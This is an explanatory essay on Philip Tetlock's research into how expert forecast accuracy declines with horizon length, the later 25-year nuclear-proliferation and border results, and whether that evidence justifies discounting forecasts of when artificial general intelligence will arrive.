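# Tetlock's finding on long-range expert forecasts and its use against AGI timelines

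## What did Tetlock find, and where does the five-year claim come from?

A common claim is that experts do no better than chance when they predict events more than five years ahead. People usually credit it to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who spent two decades collecting and scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics. Some people now cite the claim to argue that a forecast putting artificial general intelligence (AGI) ten or twenty years away is worthless. AGI here means an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do.

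Tetlock found that experts forecast poorly, and that they did worse on distant events than on near ones. He wrote that their accuracy declined "toward" chance at five years, which is a weaker claim than the popular version. When he published, he had almost no results for forecasts beyond five years.

### How the study worked

The study ran from 1984 to 2004, and most people now call it Expert Political Judgment (EPJ), after the 2005 book that reports it. Tetlock initially complained that experts fill the news with predictions and nobody tracks how often they are right. In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq explained away their failed forecasts by saying that the weapons would still turn up, or that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the prudent mistake to make. Tetlock wanted questions whose answers both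 sides of such a dispute would have to accept.

Tetlock recruited 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years of experience, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). In their lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner explain that the experts were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, all anonymous volunteers.

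Most of the questions were about the future of some 60 countries, and a typical question had three possible answers that covered every case. For example, experts judged whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years, and whether the party that held the legislature would have lost, kept or strengthened its majority two elections later. Other questions covered inflation, defence spending, coups, borders and nuclear weapons. The expert rated how likely each answer was from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Some accounts of EPJ mention about 28,000 predictions and others 82,361 because a single prediction on a three-answer question takes three probabilities.

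The forecasts looked from one to 25 years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser went through the details in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, and checked several of them with Tetlock. By 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. So in the book's results, "short-term" means one or two years and "long-term" usually means three to five, with a few longer forecasts mixed in.

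Tetlock compared the experts with several benchmarks. Each expert answered questions about two countries inside their own field and two outside it, so the same professionals also served as well-informed non-experts, whom he called "dilettantes". He also tested Berkeley undergraduates, simple rules that predicted more of the same, and more elaborate statistical models. Another benchmark, the "dart-throwing chimp", is a hypothetical forecaster with no information who gives every answer the same probability, so 33% each on a three-answer question. This is what "chance" means throughout Tetlock's work.

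### What the scores mean

Tetlock scored two skills. The first is calibration, or how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should happen. EPJ's experts were overconfident. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner's popular 2015 book, about 15% of the events the experts gave no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they called certain did not.

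A good forecaster needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster with good discrimination says 80% before most of the wet days and 10% before most of the dry ones.

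The Brier score puts both skills into one number. Take the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The chimp, with 33% on each of three answers, scores about 0.22 every time. The Brier score also splits into parts:

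Brier score = variation in outcomes + calibration score − discrimination score

The variation depends on the questions, so the forecaster can't change it. Lower is better for the calibration score, which measures error, and higher is better for the discrimination score, which measures a gain.

Figure 2.4 of Tetlock's book has the results that matter most for the five-year claim. The table below gives them and uses Tetlock's key to convert the scores into plainer units. A calibration score of .01 means that probabilities missed the real frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and .04 means about 20 points. A discrimination score of .01 means that the forecasts captured about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and .04 means 24%.

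| Forecasts | Calibration score | Average miss | Discrimination score | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, short-term | .023 | about 15 points | .027 | about 16% |
| Experts, long-term | .026 | about 16 points | .021 | about 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | .024 | about 15 points | .023 | about 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | .020 | about 14 points | .021 | about 13% |

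Experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years, and about 13% over three to five. Random guessing would explain none. As the horizon grew, the experts lost roughly a fifth of their discrimination and their calibration got slightly worse, but they kept most of their advantage over chance. Muehlhauser, who had heard the claim before he looked up the scores, remarks that the drop was smaller than he had assumed. The figure gives no separate score for five years because it pools all forecasts of three years or more.

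The experts do less well in a second calculation with the same numbers, which compares them with a hypothetical forecaster who knows only the base rates, meaning how often each kind of outcome tends to happen, and states them every time. This forecaster makes no calibration error and has no discrimination, so both scores are zero. The experts come out .004 ahead in the short term (they gain .027 and lose .023) and .005 behind in the long term. Both margins are tiny, but they suggest that the experts' probabilities at three to five years did contain information, and that poor calibration lowered their score slightly more than this information raised it. Someone who pulled the experts' forecasts back toward the base rates could still have got some use out of them.

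The people who did better on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones, according to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. That pattern would be unlikely if the long-term forecasts were mere guesses.

### How the experts compared with everyone else

The table's more embarrassing result for experts, which has little to do with time, is that non-experts did about as well. At the longer horizon the two groups had the same discrimination score, and the non-experts had better calibration. A specialist on China forecast China about as well as a colleague who worked on Latin America and read the newspapers. Both groups did far better than the undergraduates. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins calls the undergraduates' performance "truly woeful" and adds that people who quote the study rarely mention them.

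Gardner and Tetlock report in their Cato Unbound essay that the average expert in Tetlock's study was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everybody. A model can't beat chance on events that are pure noise, so some of what the experts missed was predictable.

The averages also hide a difference between two kinds of expert, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere and speak with great confidence, while foxes draw on many ideas and often say "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than the chimp, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule too, though not by much. Some hedgehogs protested that the questions were too short-term, and that the broad direction of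 history is easier to predict than next year's events. Tetlock replied that the hedgehogs disagreed with one another about where history was going, so at most a few of them could be right. That is a fair answer to the hedgehogs, but it doesn't settle whether long-run trends are predictable, which EPJ had too few long forecasts to test.

The experts did only a little better than the chimp, but the economist Bryan Caplan, as Collins reports, thinks this comparison is too hard on them. Tetlock chose difficult questions and offered only sensible answers, so the chimp could not pick an absurd one and benefited from the knowledge of whoever wrote the options. With some easy questions included, the experts would have beaten it by much more. Collins accepts this but still thinks the proper standard is the more-of-the-same rule, which the experts fail to meet. He seems right about short-term questions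 on growth or inflation, where there is a recent trend to extend. The rule is less useful for an event with no track record, so the comparison is harder to make.

The experts also answered alone, many of them probably off the top of their heads, and Tetlock did not give them the base rates. Gardner and Tetlock themselves write that this is hardly the ideal way to forecast.

### From "toward chance" to "no better than chance"

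Early accounts of the book exaggerated its findings, but not about the five-year limit. A World Bank blog post, *(Not) predicting the future*, passed on the verdict from Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review that experts are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". Introducing an interview with Tetlock in *Wired*, Jonah Lehrer wrote that pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time, so a chimp would have beaten the vast majority of them. These claims don't fit Tetlock's own summary, in which the average expert did slightly better than random guessing.

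The five-year claim reached a wide audience in September 2012, when Tetlock and the political scientist Michael Horowitz published "Trending Upward" in *Foreign Policy*. The article was about Global Trends, a series of US National Intelligence Council reports that look 15 to 20 years ahead. The Monkey Cage blog published a long extract that month in *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*. Horowitz and Tetlock wrote that predicting events five years out is so hard that most experts do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". They also doubted that anyone could do much better than chance at 15 to 20 years. The first statement is a harsh but defensible summary of EPJ. The second is an opinion, and they worded it as one, since Tetlock had no scores yet for forecasts that long. A hurried reader could easily take the two statements as a single finding.

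The blog Farnam Street repeated the five-year sentence under a headline that made a stronger claim. In December 2012, The Washington Times compared long-term forecasts to monkeys tossing darts, though the same story quoted Tetlock making the point more mildly.

In the first chapter of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock complains that retelling had turned his finding into the claim that all expert forecasts are useless, which he and Gardner call nonsense. They say the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy declined with longer forecasts, "approaching the dart-throwing-chimpanzee level three to five years out". Tetlock admits that he had used the chimp metaphor himself and for a while enjoyed the attention it brought.

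Yet the same book contains the passage that people now quote most. On page 243, Tetlock writes that he knows of no evidence that "geopolitical or economic forecasters" can predict anything ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious" and the lucky hits that any large set of forecasts will include. He draws on chaos theory to explain why. In systems like the weather, tiny initial differences grow into enormous ones, and he thinks politics works in much the same way. He adds that in his own data, "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out".

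A few small changes turn that wording into the popular claim. "Toward chance" becomes "to chance", although the experts still had most of their discrimination at three to five years. "Five years out" becomes "beyond five years", where Tetlock had almost no data. "Geopolitical or economic forecasters" becomes "experts", which includes people who forecast population, climate or technology. The sentence about ten years is also easy to misread. In 2015 there was little evidence that anyone could forecast politics ten years ahead, partly because hardly anyone had scored such forecasts.

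Tetlock himself contributed to some of these changes. At a seminar the same year, which the website Edge published as *Edge Master Class 2015*, he said that on five-year questions it is "very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the dart-throwing chimpanzee". He added that those who manage it still do no better than simple extrapolation. Someone who heard only these remarks might understandably conclude that forecasting stops working at year five.

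Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues have since written, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly EPJ's experts had done. The experts struggled to beat outsiders to their field, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators, but EPJ did not show that they were no better than chimps. Their accuracy did fall as they forecast further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the moment in history and the kind of outcome. Tetlock and his colleagues also write that EPJ did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, and that it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". Such data became available only in 2022, when forecasts on a small set of 25-year questions about nuclear weapons and national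 borders could be scored.

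## Can experts forecast anything more than five years ahead?

The little evidence there is suggests that experts can forecast some subjects more than five years ahead. Few people have scored forecasts that long, and Tetlock's best-known later work adds little evidence because most of its questions had shorter horizons than those in *Expert Political Judgment*.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year the team picked the best 2% of its forecasters, named them "superforecasters" and had them work in groups (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

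Most of the forecasts were for one to six months ahead, though some were for more than a year. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports that plots accuracy against the time left before a question closed. Accuracy is measured by the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't. Guessing scores .5 and perfect sorting scores 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to .5. Superforecasters scored well above that, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

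EPJ's experts kept most of their discrimination at three to five years, so ordinary foresight probably doesn't run out after one. The difference probably comes from the questions. IARPA chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, which removed the easy cases that raise everyone's score. How soon accuracy falls to chance therefore depends on the questions as well as the horizon.

Muehlhauser thinks the superforecasters' results are compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer horizons, but he adds that nobody can tell from these data. Kokotajlo points out that information about the weather is useful for only days, while information about the climate is useful for decades. The superforecasters' questions mostly closed within a year, so the results can't show whether they relied on short-lived or long-lived information.

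### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The 25-year questions that could be scored in 2022 came from a small side project of EPJ. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 countries was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A country counted only if it announced that it had the weapons and had tested at least one. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes, by secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues give the scores in their 2023 paper.

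Four of the 1988 group counted as proliferation experts because they had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons. So did eleven of the 1997 group, who had written about the subject, and nine of that group counted as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. In the end three countries qualified as new nuclear powers (India and Pakistan in 1998, North Korea in 2006), and nine of the 40 borders changed. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

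| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | .02 | .03 | .05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | .03 | .06 | .08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | .02 | .09 | .10 |
| *Share of candidates that went nuclear* | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Borders: experts | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Borders: non-experts | .06 | .07 | .15 |
| Borders: base rate | .09 | .11 | .17 |
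| *Share of borders that changed* | 10% | 13% | 23% |

The base rate is a demanding benchmark because it uses the frequencies that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. On proliferation, experts still made half as much error as the base rate at 25 years, and non-experts made about a fifth less than the base rate. On borders, both groups made about a third less error than the base rate at 5 and 10 years but only an eighth less at 25, so they lost most of their advantage with time.

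The raw scores make the decline look worse than it was. Every row gets worse from left to right, including the base-rate rows, which involve no foresight, because more events have had time to occur. For example, North Korea's 2006 nuclear test falls within the period of a ten-year question asked in 1997, but not a five-year one. If an event has probability p and a forecaster always says p, the average Brier score is p × (1 − p), which is .02 when p is 2% and just over .10 when p is 12%. On nuclear weapons, the base-rate error grew about fivefold between 5 and 25 years, while the experts' error grew two and a half times.

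AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the events are. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to three commentators, reports that the proliferation experts scored .98 at 5 years and .97 at 25, while the non-experts fell from .93 to .89. On borders, the scores fell from .86 to .75, which is a real loss of accuracy but still well above .5, the score for random guessing.

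The experts did better on India, Pakistan and North Korea, giving each an average probability of between 71% and 75% over 25 years, while the non-experts gave them between 51% and 54%. The experts also gave lower probabilities to most of the countries that never built a bomb, such as Japan (5% against 10%) and Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%). Their biggest miss was Iran, at 52%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested in 2006.

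The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods, a mistake that matters more as the horizon grows. If the risk of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Someone who sees a 10% chance over five years should therefore see about 19% over ten and 41% over twenty-five. Most people who started at 10% or more gave later estimates below what the formula requires, though the proliferation experts came closest to it. Some forecasters may have expected the risk to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues think it more likely that they stuck too closely to their first number.

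### How much weight the 25-year results can bear

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which its authors point out. Only 15 proliferation experts took part, and the nuclear result depends on three countries. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Their answer scale was marked in tenths, which forced them to round small risks, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock had little hope of finding skill at 25 years, and he asked questions that far ahead only when he had the chance.

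He also picked topics that forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, and some countries, such as Pakistan, were obviously more likely to build a bomb than others. The list left out very unlikely candidates like Iceland, but it included Sweden and Brazil. Such easy cases don't explain why the experts beat the generalists, because the experts still did better when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that went nuclear, and again when they added Iran and other states under close watch. But the easy cases probably do explain part of the very high scores that both groups got.

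Another problem is that the experts' lead rests on a single run of history. They would still have scored better than the non-experts if Iran had built a nuclear bomb, which they had thought quite likely, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out. In 1997 they put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the non-experts put it at 13%. Nobody can say whether the experts judged that risk correctly or were lucky.

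Tetlock and colleagues also fit curves to the scores and extend them. In these projections, the border forecasters lose their advantage over someone who always says 50% after a little more than 50 years, while the proliferation experts are still ahead after 100. The projections are weak evidence, because the curves are based on only three forecast horizons and always saying 50% is a poor strategy for events this rare.

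### Old forecasts of technology and society

Many organisations have published forecasts for ten or more years ahead, so another approach is to go back and check them. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that he could learn very little. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what counted as reliable. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple benchmark. Without one, it is hard to tell whether being right half the time is impressive, because a guesser might have been right a tenth of the time or most of the time. Often nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

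The published evaluations share many of these problems and reach different conclusions. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) looked at 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges rated fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) rated a set of forecasts from the 1990s as quite accurate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that accuracy fell as the horizon grew, and that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

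Muehlhauser thought the method of Fye and colleagues unusually transparent, so he paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts only. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents and was able to check 435. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. On their face, these figures contradict the idea that accuracy falls as the forecast horizon lengthens.

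Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, on either side, unless the forecast gave its own range of dates. A ten-year forecast could thus be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. If the success rate stays the same while the allowed error triples, the longer forecasts are less precise.

Muehlhauser found other faults after the study was done. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, with some strange results. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990 counted as a failure because employment had passed 55% in 1985, just too early for the 30% rule. The actual figure for 1990 was 58.5%. Mullins reports that forecasts at every horizon beat random guessing, but Muehlhauser finds her model of a random guess unconvincing and advises against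 drawing any major conclusion from the study.

The same caution applies to its worst result for experts. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 48% for forecasts that extended a numerical trend. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and some were very hard to judge. One was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, though vaccines against particular diseases had already existed for decades.

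### Newer data

Forecasting websites now record thousands of dated probabilities, which solves the problem of vague predictions. But when the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked for public data on how accuracy changes with distance into the future, it found very little on forecasts made more than one year ahead, let alone ten. The blogger niplav analysed two such sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, and found that predictions made long before a question resolved were generally less accurate than later ones. Yet questions that ran for longer tended to get more accurate predictions overall, apparently because they were easier. niplav could not easily estimate from these data how far ahead forecasts become random.

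Field experiments let researchers test long-range forecasts without waiting years for the results. Some trials of aid programmes have already followed people for five to ten years, and a forecaster who hasn't seen the results can predict them today. A researcher proposed such a study, using seven trials, in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* on the funding site Manifund. According to a later report on Manifund, experienced forecasters and academics both predicted short-run and long-run effects significantly better than lay people. So knowledge or practice helps in forecasting outcomes more than five years ahead, at least for the effects of a particular programme. Predicting the effect of a known cause may well be easier than predicting whether an event will happen.

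Experts did worse on biological weapons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, who asked futurists and biosecurity specialists how likely various groups were to carry out attacks between 2013 and 2022. The higher ends of their estimates add up to 5.4 attacks, and apparently one took place. This is only one count of a very rare kind of event, but it fits the worry that specialists overrate the dangers they study. The proliferation experts were no more prone to this than generalists.

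The most recent large comparison covers a shorter period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. Their forecasts for later decades cannot be scored yet.

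### Is long-range forecasting possible in principle?

Some sceptics think no amount of data will help, because the world can't be forecast that far ahead. They rely on the chaos argument that Tetlock used in *Superforecasting*, and add that nobody can measure the present precisely enough to catch every small difference that will matter later. They also argue that once events have left their expected course, nobody can know whether other forces will bring them back or drive them further away. On this view, a forecaster with a good 25-year record has been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues name the writer Nassim Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth among those who have called such forecasting impossible.

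Tetlock and colleagues reply that subjects differ in how fast they become unpredictable, and that some systems correct themselves. A government that wants a nuclear bomb runs into sanctions, nervous allies and the difficulty of enriching uranium, and one accident or election doesn't remove these obstacles. Daniel Treisman, commenting on their work, calls this "causal regularity" and gives the effect of economic development on democracy as an example of something that is easier to predict over the long run. The chaos argument works best against forecasts of particular events at particular times, and is much weaker against forecasts of slow trends or of which countries are most likely to do something within 25 years.

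Regularity may also explain why expertise helped with nuclear programmes but not with borders. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests that nuclear programmes are technical enough for a well-informed newspaper reader to misjudge them, whereas a border dispute is easier for an outsider to follow. Treisman adds that the causes of border changes vary too much from case to case for specialists to learn general lessons. Both explanations are plausible, but both came after the results. Border changes were still somewhat predictable, since experts and generalists both beat the base rate, even though the experts had no advantage over the generalists.

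Poast instead objects that a good theory of politics rarely gives a plain yes or no. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to war and instability, assuming NATO would dissolve, but NATO expanded. A scorer who ignored that condition would mark Mearsheimer wrong, even though his forecast was never tested. Poast is right that scores can leave out such conditions, but forecasters can also easily use them to avoid a bad score.

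The proliferation results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing is predictable beyond five years. They are consistent with a milder scepticism, that most important questions are at least as hard to forecast as the border questions. Testing that view would require a fair sample of important questions, and nobody knows how to list all the questions the sample should be drawn from. Tetlock and colleagues propose that each side choose questions it expects the other to get wrong, and commit in advance to how far the results would change its mind. They have in mind a follow-up tournament that would run from 2024 to 2049.

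## Does the finding justify discounting AGI timelines?

Tetlock's finding is a reason to distrust precise dates for AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. It also gives more reason to distrust distant dates than near ones, which is a problem for anyone who cites it to argue that AGI won't come soon.

### Who uses the finding

Published arguments that use the five-year limit against AI forecasts seem to be rare. The clearest is in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post cites Tetlock for the claim that accuracy falls rapidly as forecasts look further ahead, and it accepts forecasts of one year and perhaps five. Beyond that, it argues, accuracy is so hard to estimate that a forecast becomes "almost useless from a policy view". The post is about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity rather than the date of AGI, but the same reasoning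 would apply to both.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveys 352 machine-learning researchers and then questions whether such experts can foresee AI progress. It cites EPJ's finding that experts did worse than crude extrapolation in politics, and acknowledges that AI may seem even harder to predict because it relies on scientific breakthroughs. In response, it argues that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular", even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. It adds that an average of many forecasts tends to beat a randomly chosen forecaster.

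Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about expert forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later survey of 2,778 researchers. They cite Tetlock again and say that their participants have no known skill at forecasting, disagree widely and change their answers when the wording of a question changes. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Neither paper mentions a five-year limit.

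*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) mentions Tetlock's finding as a limit of roughly five years on geopolitical forecasts. In the same sentence, it contrasts this limit with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady rate. Moore's law was a good guide to the semiconductor industry for nearly 50 years.

Other sceptics don't rely on the five-year claim. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) says that experts predict badly in many fields, probably including AI, but it doesn't name Tetlock. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton cite him in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but for other points. Their main objection is that human extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate a probability. Hickman, who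 works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor object less to forecasts of AI milestones, and their complaint about AGI forecasts is mostly that nobody agrees on what AGI is. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's logical argument that nobody can predict the course of history.

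Tetlock himself responded to the poor accuracy of five-year forecasts by calling for more long-range forecasts and for someone to keep track of them. In a 2012 article, which Farnam Street quotes, he and Horowitz advise people who want to judge the distant future better to make numerical estimates and have them scored "over long stretches of time".

### Does evidence from politics carry over to AI?

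Applying EPJ's finding to AGI assumes that accuracy falls with forecast length in much the same way for AGI as for the topics in EPJ. But it fell at different rates even among those topics, and Tetlock's forecasters did much better on nuclear weapons at 25 years than on borders. A new technology could be easier or harder to forecast than both.

AGI looks hard to forecast for several reasons. Forecasters can start from how often recurring events such as elections and recessions happen, but the first arrival of AGI is a one-time event. Nobody has a track record of predicting it, and it may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. AI Impacts checked AI against a published list of features linked to good and bad expert predictions and found several of the features linked to bad predictions, though it hadn't investigated how much they matter.

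Popper's argument is an extreme version of this worry. He claimed that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will only discover later. This argument is strong against claims to know how engineers will build AGI, but weaker against forecasts of when they will, because people can sometimes predict a machine's performance without knowing what will produce it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in their 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They were looking only two years ahead, though. Moore's law is better evidence about long horizons, because it held for decades while the engineering behind it kept changing.

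Moore's law has its own weakness as a precedent, because chip companies adopted it as a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The report, drafted mainly by AI models under the direction of researchers at the think tank RAND, still rates trends in computing power as one of the most robust signals about AI's future. It adds that computing power is necessary for new abilities but doesn't guarantee them.

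The weak point in forecasts that rely on trends is that progress towards general intelligence has no agreed scale like the ratings for chess programs. Ajeya Cotra tried to get around this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Scott Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly*. She estimated how much computing power the human brain has and how much more it would take to train an AI of that size. She then projected how fast computers would get cheaper and how much more people would be willing to spend on them. In her model, AGI becomes likely around when somebody can afford the training. Her median date was 2052, but two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because she had overestimated the cost of computing and partly because language models had impressed her.

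The price of computing is fairly easy to project, but the brain's computing power is harder to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say the assumptions about the brain are much shakier than those scientists use to estimate the risk from asteroids. They are right, so a steady trend in hardware isn't enough to give a precise date for AGI.

EPJ still offers some support for using trends, since its experts were less accurate than simple extrapolation. Someone who takes that result seriously should give less weight to AI researchers' hunches and more to AI trend lines, which have been rising quickly.

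### What would replace the experts?

EPJ defined chance as a probability of one third for each of three answers. The question of when AGI will arrive has no fixed list of answers, so the level of chance depends on how the possible dates are divided. With two options, "by 2036" and "later", chance gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 50%. If "later" is split into "2037 to 2056" and "after 2056", that probability falls to 33%.

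Anyone who discards the experts' forecasts therefore has to choose another starting estimate, even if only by acting as though AGI won't come for a long time. To see how much depends on this choice, suppose that AGI has the same chance p of arriving each year until it does. As with the nuclear forecasts, the chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Years until 50% |
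| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 69 |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 23 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 14 |

All three yearly chances sound small, and most people would struggle to say which is right. But over 20 years, the lowest makes AGI unlikely and the highest makes it likely. Tetlock's data give no reason to prefer one row over another.

The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes a starting estimate of zero for human extinction because it has never happened. The same rule would give zero to AGI, and would have given zero to the first aeroplane and the first atomic bomb. Zero is also an extremely confident forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that under the logarithmic scoring rule Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

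Laplace's rule of succession is a more sensible starting point when there is a record of no successes. After n years without an event, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next year, and m/(n + m + 1) that it happens within the next m years. Researchers have been trying to build thinking machines since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, about 70 years ago, so the rule gives 1.4% for the next year and 22% for the next twenty. The rule uses only the field's age, so a year in the 1960s, when the field was tiny, counts as much as a year now. Counting money or computing power instead of years would give a higher number, because most of the effort has been recent.

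So 22% is a defensible estimate of the chance of AGI within 20 years for someone who ignores the experts entirely. It is lower than most of the experts' own forecasts, but far too high to dismiss.

### Which way does doubt move a date?

In 2023, Alexander reviewed the researcher surveys, Metaculus and Cotra's model, and found all three unimpressive. He asked whether he should replace his whole essay on AI forecasts with the words "WE DON'T KNOW", and tentatively answered no. Poor forecasts can still contain some information, and almost everyone already has a view on whether AGI is more likely in 20 years or in 20,000.

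His other reason is that people use "we don't know" to cheat. Without noticing, they reason that "We don't know that it's definitely soon, therefore it must be late." Others make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Most of the forecasts he had reviewed put AGI 10 to 40 years away, and he thought shifting that range to correct for the forecasters' supposed bias would probably make it less accurate. The forecasters had already thought about their biases, and each camp tends to see bias only in the other.

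Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AGI will arrive between 15 and 30 years from now. A critic persuades her that she is overconfident, so she widens her 80% range to between 5 and 60 years. If she splits the remaining 20% evenly between the two ends, her probability that AGI arrives within five years rises from almost zero to 10%, and her probability of very late dates rises too.

Doubt about an expert's forecast can move it in a particular direction if the reader has a firm estimate of their own. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 50% chance within 20 years, and a reader moves only halfway from their own estimate to the expert's. If the reader started at the 18% in the top row of the table above, the result is 34%. If they started at the 64% in the bottom row, it is 57%. The reader distrusts the expert equally in both cases, so whether the result is below or above the expert's 50% depends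 on the reader's own estimate.

Evidence of bias would be another good reason to move a date, but it has to come from somewhere other than Tetlock's finding about long-range forecasts. In 2015, AI Impacts thought that published AGI predictions were biased toward early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and early predictions are more likely to be published. It guessed that the first effect made predictions about two decades too early and the second less than one decade. More recent evidence suggests the opposite bias. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concludes that AI researchers have historically been too pessimistic about what AI would soon be able to do.

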